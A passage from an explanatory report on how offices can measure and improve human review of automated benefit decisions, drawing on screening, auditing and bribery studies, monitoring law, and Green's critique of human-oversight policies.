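None of these differences was statistically significant. For cancer detection, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 0.02 percentage points to a gain of 0.04. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, a gain of 0.05 points, so the trial is fairly strong evidence against a benefit of that size.

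This is probably because there was little decline to correct. In a further analysis, individual readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. The share of women they recalled fell from 6.4% in the first case to 4.6% in the 40th, but this reduced false alarms without noticeably reducing the number of cancers found.

The trial changed only the order of the cases, so it did not test whether breaks or changes of task help. Readers could take breaks as usual, and the researchers did not record how many they took. The trial also did not test whether a second reader helps, since both groups had a second reader. Because a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, the comparison provides little evidence about a reader's third hour of work.

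### Longer sessions and false alarms

Readers often went through several batches in a row, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) could use the trial's records to study longer sessions, of up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Most readers take over two hours to get through that many. Detection still did not fall. Readers sped up from about 74 seconds per case to 55, and their recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference amounts to 28,400 fewer recalls a year.

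The recall rate went back up after a break, and it rose most after long breaks. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had already found that seven readers at one centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The 2024 paper therefore recommends letting readers work without interruption for as long as they choose. But readers decided when to stop, so those who felt tired could take a break before their work suffered. The finding supports letting people choose their own breaks more strongly than it supports making them work two hours without one.

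A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, summarised in the 2024 paper, did find a small drop in cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases of a session, radiologists' detection rate fell by 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women (5%), and their false alarms fell by ten per 1,000 (19%). The study was observational and left out the cancers that screening missed.

Both sets of results fit a change in the readers' response criterion better than a loss of sensitivity. Readers seem to require stronger evidence to recall someone as a session goes on, and a break partly resets this threshold. If the same happens in an office, a break would make reviewers more willing to override the system but no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

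A higher threshold would probably do more harm in an office than it did in English breast screening. Only about a fifth of the women recalled in the trial had cancer, so readers could recall far fewer women and still find nearly all the cancers. In the original example office, 120 of 218 overrides were right, so a reviewer who grows more reluctant to change outputs has fewer needless overrides to give up and will soon miss real errors too. A break could therefore help more in the office than in the screening centre, but a study of mammograms can't establish that.

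### Moving reviewers to other cases

Even a rested reviewer may still assume the automated decision is right when she opens her thousandth rent subsidy file. If she moves to a different type of case, she has to read more carefully because she doesn't yet know what an ordinary file looks like.

A reviewer who has just rotated in doesn't yet know what a wrong output looks like. Suppose she moves to rent subsidies from another scheme, where the software removes one-off payments from an applicant's income. She will probably assume that the rent subsidy software does the same, and approve a refusal that wrongly counts back pay as income. The colleague she replaced may have known about this fault for years.

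Experience can matter a great deal, as it did for the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. A reviewer who moves to another benefit still knows how to read a payslip and when to doubt a document, but she loses some of the advantage of her experience and needs time to regain it.

Reviewers do find the work monotonous. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which a total of twelve people each had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers. They often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for unjustly awarded points using what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. This supports reducing boredom but also suggests caution about rotation, because a reviewer who moves to a new system has to learn its weaknesses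 from scratch. The workshops did not test rotation.

How often people move may decide whether rotation helps at all. Suppose reviewers who stay in the same job detect 60% of errors. Reviewers who move detect only 45% for the first two months, while they learn, and 66% after that. If they move every six months, their average is

(2 × 45% + 4 × 66%) / 6 = 59%

so the office does slightly worse than if everyone had stayed. If they move once a year, the average is 62.5%. The break-even point is seven months. These detection rates are invented, and the calculation generously assumes that the improvement lasts until the next move. The new cases will eventually become routine too, and a very long interval then brings back the original problem.

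An office can limit the loss of expertise from rotation by moving only a few people at a time, so every team keeps members who know its cases. Reviewers can also write down the system's known faults for whoever takes over. The office could instead keep reviewers in their usual jobs and give them other cases one day a week, which would preserve more of their expertise but might do less to break their routine.

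### Changing who checks whom

Personal familiarity is less of a risk for a reviewer of automated decisions than for a factory inspector, because the reviewer is checking a computer system rather than people who could offer friendship or bribes. Reviewers can trust a familiar system too much, but changing their colleagues won't fix that. Personal relationships matter more when a case auditor scores the same people every month, or when two officials make second decisions on each other's cases. Such relationships may also influence a reviewer who regularly handles applications from the same employer or landlord.

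#### Returning factory auditors

Many international brands pay auditors to check their suppliers for blocked fire exits, child labour, unpaid wages and similar violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. When at least one member of the audit team had inspected the factory before, the team reported about 4% fewer violations, an average of 6.2 instead of 6.5.

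Factories tend to improve after each audit, which would also reduce the number of violations found on later visits. The researchers allowed for this by comparing each factory with itself and adjusting for whether the audit was its first, second or third. The auditing company also told them that it assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, so it probably didn't send returning auditors to the factories that had improved most. But the study is observational, and nobody knows how many violations each factory had. New auditors may have noticed things that returning auditors overlooked, or reported trivial matters that returning auditors rightly ignored.

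Experience had a larger effect than familiarity. According to the study's estimates, teams whose longest-serving member had been with the auditing company for five years reported roughly 20% more violations than teams where that figure was one year. Seven additional training courses were also associated with about one more reported violation per audit. A company that replaced a returning auditor who had five years' experience with a first-year recruit would therefore probably learn less about the factory.

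Auditors keep most of this experience when they move to another factory, since fire exits and payrolls are much the same everywhere. Changing which factories an auditor inspects therefore loses less experience than changing the kind of work the auditor does. Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors regularly. They also found that audits paid for by the factory or its agents reported 8% fewer violations than those paid for by the brand, so who pays seems to matter more than whether the auditor has been there before.

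In financial auditing, many countries require the partner in charge of a company's audit to hand over to a colleague after some years. These rules show that lawmakers worry about partners becoming too familiar with clients, but not that the handover improves audits. Short and colleagues note that calls for rotation have mostly been about replacing the whole audit firm. Replacing a firm removes everyone who knows the client, so its effects would be a poor guide to what happens when an office reassigns one case auditor.

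#### Bribery games

In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate officials regularly in posts vulnerable to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999; final version 2004) tested the idea in a laboratory game.

One player acts as a firm and the other as an official, although the instructions use neutral terms. The firm can offer a bribe of up to nine tokens, and the official receives triple whatever she accepts. She then makes either an honest decision, which pays each of them 36 tokens, or a corrupt one, which pays the firm 56 and the official 30 and takes three tokens from each of the 16 other participants. Each time an official accepts a bribe, there is a 0.3% chance that both players lose everything.

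If the firm pays a six-token bribe and a two-token fee, and the official makes the corrupt decision, both end the round with 48 tokens. But if she takes the bribe and decides honestly, she ends with 54. A selfish official therefore has reason to make the corrupt decision only if she expects the same firm to bribe her again.

When the same two people played together for 30 rounds, officials made the corrupt decision in 43.3% of rounds. When players were paired at random every round, the figure fell to 14.3%, and the average bribe offered fell from 2.93 tokens to 1.65. The results for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with the same game, so participants were not randomly assigned to fixed or changing partners.

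Other experiments had similar results. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often when their partners changed. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes.

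Real rotation is much weaker than the rotation in Abbink's experiment, because officials who move every few years still have plenty of time to build relationships. The experiment also left out the time and effort of learning a new job. Above all, it concerned people who knowingly made a bad decision for money. It is good evidence that changing partners can disrupt a corrupt bargain, but it doesn't suggest that rotation would make an honest, bored reviewer read files more carefully.

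An office can easily change who checks whom by having software randomly assign a case auditor to each sampled review. Random assignment was one of the changes that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. Auditors stay with the same type of case, so the office loses no expertise. But in a team of twenty, everyone probably knows everyone else, so an auditor from another office would be more independent.

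### Testing rotation in the example office

The example office could test whether moving reviewers between case types helps if it staggers the moves. Suppose ten of its twenty reviewers handle rent subsidies and the other ten handle childcare subsidies. The office pairs each rent reviewer with a childcare reviewer and draws lots to decide when each pair swaps jobs. Two of the ten pairs swap every two months, starting in March.

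| Months | Reviewers who have swapped | Reviewers still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 0 | 20 |
| March–April | 4 | 16 |
| May–June | 8 | 12 |
| July–August | 12 | 8 |
| September–October | 16 | 4 |
| November–December | 20 | 0 |

From March to October, the office can compare reviewers who have swapped with those who are still waiting. A busy season that makes everyone less careful would affect both groups, so the office is unlikely to mistake it for an effect of rotation. Equal numbers of people move in each direction, so it also matters less if errors are harder to spot in one scheme than in the other.

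The main outcome would be the share of planted errors that reviewers correct. With two planted errors per reviewer each month, the office would collect 480 results in a year. After allowing for differences between reviewers and between months, it could estimate the effect of swapping to within about 15 percentage points. Five planted errors a month would narrow this to about ten points, but would raise the share of wrong outputs from 2% to about 3%. The trial could detect a large benefit or loss, but many offices would have to run it together to detect the 2.5-point gain from yearly moves calculated above.

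The office should analyze the first two months after a swap separately from later months, because a single average could hide an early loss followed by a gain. It also needs to keep planting errors after December. Otherwise, it won't know whether the last reviewers to move improved once they had learned the job, or whether the first ones had already become less attentive again.

One drawback of rotation is that a reviewer who doesn't yet know a scheme's exceptions may needlessly override outputs that correctly apply them. These overrides should be measured in the same way as after a training course.

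Swapping reviewers can also create a backlog. If a reviewer needs 24 minutes per case instead of 18 in her first month after a swap, she completes 375 cases instead of 500. Four such reviewers together leave 500 applications undecided. The office should decide beforehand how large a backlog, or how large a fall in detection, would make it end the trial, because the applicants affected didn't volunteer for it.

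Changes of task within a shift are easier to test because nobody has to learn a new job. Each morning, the office could draw lots to decide which reviewers change tasks every hour and which choose their own breaks. Within a few months, everyone would have worked both ways many times, so the office could compare each reviewer's results under the two arrangements.

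## How can the checks be combined without distorting the reviews?

A measure of review can become unreliable once reviewers' pay or reputation depends on it, because they may learn to improve their scores without examining cases any better. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

### Measures that become targets

A minimum review time is the easiest target to meet without doing the work. Anna, one of the two reviewers compared in the section on review time, spends 15 seconds on each of 400 files a month. If her office sets a minimum of 60 seconds, she can leave each file open for another 45. Every sign-off would then meet the minimum, and she would waste five hours a month waiting.

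Override quotas do more damage because they change decisions. In the original example office, reviewers change 218 of 10,000 outputs, and 178 final decisions are wrong. If a manager demands an override rate of 5%, reviewers must make 282 more overrides. If they pick these at random from the outputs they would have accepted, they fix two or three more errors and wrongly change about 280 correct outputs. The number of wrong decisions rises to about 455.

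A quota for overrides can arise without anyone announcing one. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), a survey of 41 policies, notes that European and British guidance warned organisations against agreeing with an algorithm too often, because regulators may then treat the decisions as solely automated. A nervous manager could easily turn that warning into a request for more overrides. The EDPS checklist gives override frequency as an example performance indicator for oversight, but also warns that a system needing frequent human intervention should not be in use.

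Reviewers can also satisfy a scoring rubric mechanically, by pasting the applicant's income into a standard sentence and clicking through every attachment. If reviewers lose a bonus for each planted error they miss, they have a reason to override any decision that looks like a test.

### How monitoring affects reviewers

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft warns that monitoring can have a "chilling effect" on reviewers' willingness to question an algorithm, but it cites no experiment to support this. The experience of the Polish employment offices is consistent with the warning, since fear was one of the reasons their counsellors so rarely changed a profile.

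The Polish software required counsellors to justify only changes to a profile, so they could accept a wrong one without explanation. The EDPS checklist could create a milder version of the same imbalance, because it calls for analysis of every override but only a sample of the decision logs. Reviewers would know that someone will look at every output they change, but probably not at one they approve. An office can reduce the imbalance by analysing overrides mainly to find faults in the system, and by treating a missed error as seriously as a mistaken override.

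The Dutch draft says organisations should not punish reviewers for making a mistake, but adds that incorrect decisions can still have consequences and that the organisation must be able to assess the quality of review. It does not specify where support ends and punishment begins. It would be sensible to distinguish errors of judgement from lack of effort. A reviewer who read the payslips but misunderstood them needs an explanation, while a manager should step in if a reviewer keeps signing off files without opening them after the office has given her enough time and told her what it expects.

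### Limits in data protection and employment law

Review times, audit scores and planted-case results are personal data about the reviewers, so the GDPR protects reviewers as well as applicants. The employer needs a legal basis for collecting the data, must tell staff what it collects and why, and may collect only what that purpose requires. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. An employer can justify logging the time a reviewer opens a file much more easily than filming her face to see whether she is reading, because it could check this less intrusively by sampling cases. If it collects planted-case results to improve training, it can't freely reuse them to choose whom to make redundant.

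In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that national courts should consider whether an employer gave advance notice of monitoring, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method was available. An office therefore has a legal reason to tell reviewers in advance about sampling and planted errors. In Germany and the Netherlands, an employer generally also needs the agreement of the works council, which represents staff, before introducing a system that monitors staff performance.

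The rules on automated decisions can protect reviewers too. If software automatically dismissed everyone whose review times fell below a threshold, the office would be making a solely automated decision about its own staff, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. In California, from July 2027, SB 947 would require an employer to corroborate such a system's output if it relied primarily on the system to discipline a reviewer.

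### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best evidence supports making case auditors independent of the people they audit. In the Gujarat experiment, pollution auditors reported more truthfully after researchers changed who assigned and paid them. This suggests that case auditors should not report to a manager whose targets depend on how many cases the team closes. The evidence is indirect, because none of those changes concerned production targets.

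The reason for keeping the sampling rule secret is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. If auditors always take files from the first week of the month, reviewers can be careful only during that week. The unannounced rechecks in Gujarat were introduced along with other changes, so the results don't show what effect secrecy had.

Combining several measures makes them harder to game. A reviewer can meet a minimum review time by waiting 45 seconds, but waiting doesn't help them notice a planted error. If they override more outputs at random, an auditor who reads the overrides will notice. To satisfy every check at once, a reviewer would have to do much of the real work. This conclusion is based on reasoning about how the measures work rather than on a trial.

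Both European guides favor using results to support reviewers before disciplining them. The EDPS checklist says failures should trigger "systemic reviews, not scapegoating", with an analysis of root causes. It also says operators should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a general fault. Neither guide tests this advice, but it makes statistical sense because one person's score on 20 planted cases depends too much on chance to justify a penalty on its own.

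### Three reviewers with the same averages

Suppose three reviewers, Anna, Ben and Clara, each handle 500 cases a month. Each averages 90 seconds per case and changes 13 outputs, an override rate of 2.6%. A manager who saw only their average review times and override rates could not tell them apart.

Clara is a careful expert. Anna reads only the 100 files that the system flags as uncertain and approves the rest. Ben reads nothing, but he leaves each file open for a minute and a half and changes 13 outputs at random.

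The case auditor examines 30 cases from each reviewer, consisting of all 13 overrides and 17 agreements drawn at random. The office also plants 20 errors in each reviewer's work, ten in flagged files and ten in unflagged ones.

| | Clara | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Override rate | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Distribution of times | 40 seconds for 375 simple cases, 240 for 125 contested ones | 15 seconds for 400 files, 390 for 100 | 90 seconds for every file |
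| Poor reviews among 17 agreements | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Correct overrides out of 13 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Planted errors corrected out of 20 | 18 | 9 | 1 |

A flat minimum of 60 seconds would flag the wrong reviewers. All of Ben's reviews would pass, while 75% of Clara's and 80% of Anna's would fail. A minimum based on the contents of each file works better. If a simple case takes at least 25 seconds to read, all of Clara's reviews pass and 400 of Anna's fail. Ben still passes, but he spends exactly as long on a one-page renewal as on a claim with twelve attachments, which is a good reason to look at his files.

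The sampled agreements distinguish Clara from the other two, but Anna and Ben look much alike until their overrides are compared. Four of Anna's overrides were right, whereas all of Ben's were wrong, as random changes usually are when 98% of outputs are correct.

These three reviewers' detection rates differ so much that their 95% intervals don't overlap, even with only 20 planted errors each. Clara's interval runs from 70% to 97%, Anna's from 26% to 66% and Ben's from 1% to 24%. Anna corrected nine of the ten errors in flagged files and none of the ten in unflagged files, which explains her score. She knows the rules well, so a course on them would not help her much.

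Suppose each reviewer also received ten real errors that month, four of them in flagged files, and that Clara corrected nine, Anna four and Ben none. Counting both missed errors and false overrides, Clara leaves five wrong decisions, Anna 15 and Ben 23. The system alone would have left ten in each reviewer's files, so only Clara's review reduced the number of wrong decisions.

The auditor still has to ask Anna and Ben why they worked this way. Anna might say she thought another team had checked the unflagged files. Ben might say his manager had warned the team that a low override rate would look bad to the regulator, so he changes about one output in forty. In that case, the office should abolish the target, because other reviewers may be responding to it in the same way. Ben's conduct is still serious, but the office's first duty is to the applicants, so it should reopen his 13 overrides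 at once and then have someone else review the files that he and Anna approved unread.

### What a round of checks costs

If a case auditor needs 20 minutes per case, examining 30 cases for each of the office's twenty reviewers takes 200 hours, or about 7% of the 3,000 hours the reviewers work in a month. A 10% sample of the month's 10,000 cases would take about 333 hours, and the office would learn less from it about each person's overrides because, at an override rate of 2.6%, the sample would include only one or two per reviewer.

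Having a second auditor independently score a fifth of the 600 cases adds 40 hours. The 400 planted cases take reviewers ten hours if they average 90 seconds each, and 120 hours if they use the full 18 minutes available for each. Preparing the planted cases takes further time.

An office can run the full set of checks twice a year instead of every month. This would take 480 hours of auditing, including the second scores, or a little over 1% of the reviewers' annual working time. Monitoring review times and override rates between rounds takes almost no extra work, and the office can do it as long as it uses the figures only to decide what to audit.

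Reading every override creates the imbalance described earlier. The auditor can reduce it by deciding the cases blind and giving feedback on agreements as well as overrides.

### Choosing what to change

The number of reviewers who make the same mistake is a useful first clue to its cause. If one reviewer in twenty overlooks back pay, she may need help, but if fifteen overlook it, the problem is more likely to be the training, the workload or the software.

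Retraining makes sense when reviewers open the right documents and have enough time but still decide wrongly, especially if they make the same mistakes without seeing the system's output.

The office should lower the caseload when reviewers don't have enough time in the working day to review each file attentively. Unless other duties filled the rest of her day, this would do little to improve Anna's reviews, because she had up to 18 minutes for each file and spent 15 seconds on most.

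Redesigning the interface is the better remedy when reviewers know the rule but the screen hides or distorts the evidence. For example, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft notes that a red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none, and recommends more neutral presentation. In Anna's case, the office could explain what the flags mean or remove them. It could then plant new errors in unflagged files to see whether the change worked.

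The office should withdraw the system if it keeps making harmful errors that reviewers can't reliably correct, even with training, time and a good interface. Green similarly concludes that an agency should improve an algorithm that needs many overrides, and stop using it if it can't be improved enough. While it investigates, the office should suspend the system for the affected cases.

When the review does more harm than the system, as in the worse version of the example office, the office should compare the system alone, officials alone, and the two together before deciding what to withdraw. If the system alone performs best, Article 22 may still prevent the office from simply removing the reviewers.

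### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green objects more broadly that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. After reviewing the evidence, he concludes that people mostly can't do what oversight policies ask of them, because they follow wrong advice and often make decisions worse when they override an algorithm. He also argues that the promise of oversight reassures the public and lets agencies adopt systems they could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who signed off.

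One of Green's examples is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis*. The court was worried about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but let judges consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a tool that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing.

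Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet according to Green, the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they didn't make the decision to use such a system.

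Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Green cites, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises reactions to its draft. Respondents also warned that responsibility could shift to individual reviewers for errors that often result from wider choices. They suggested dividing roles more clearly, with a senior person responsible for the whole process in larger organisations, and giving reviewers a way to record disagreement with the algorithm.

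Individual audit scores could make this problem worse. After a scandal, a manager could use Ben's results to blame him and leave out the instruction that led him to change outputs at random. An office should therefore keep records of targets, staffing and ignored warnings alongside the reviewers' scores.

#### What measurement can answer

The best reply to Green is that the false reassurance he describes lasts only if nobody measures whether oversight works. An office that finds that its reviewers correct only 10% of errors can no longer honestly present them as a safeguard. Measurement can also show that oversight does some good. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's call workers overrode many of the tool's errors, though he contrasts this with other studies in which wrong advice made experts' judgements worse.

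Many organisations still offer only a description of their oversight. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a British government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but these figures don't show how many errors the checks caught. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term for advertising a human's presence without evidence that the human has any effect. They cite a review of more than a hundred experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than the people and gained accuracy where it was not. Human review could therefore reduce accuracy in the example office, whose system makes fewer errors than an unaided official.

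The reply to Green has two limits. First, an organisation can withhold embarrassing results, so measurement exposes a bad system only if a regulator, court or independent auditor sees the figures. Second, a detection rate measures only how well reviewers catch departures from the rules, even if the rules themselves are unjust. Even if Polish counsellors had corrected every profile that departed from the official criteria, the third profile would still have excluded people from most forms of help. Green argues that effective oversight could even make an unjust system harder to challenge, because critics could no longer point to its mistakes.

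#### Evidence before deployment

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it for high-stakes decisions, starting with a written explanation of why it suits the decision. He would prohibit some uses however accurate the algorithm is, and would give algorithms a smaller role the more a decision depends on individual judgement. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

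The agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would use the algorithm. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggested that it improved decisions and staff could do the oversight expected of them. It would need a plan for monitoring staff afterwards, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. It would also have to publish its case and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

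Public approval addresses whether people accept the system's purpose and rules at all, which a detection rate can't measure. A good result in the advance tests can't guarantee good review later, because staff who know they are in an experiment will probably pay more attention than they would after six months of mostly correct outputs. A poor result is more informative. If reviewers miss most errors when they are fresh and know someone is watching, the agency has little reason to expect better in daily work.
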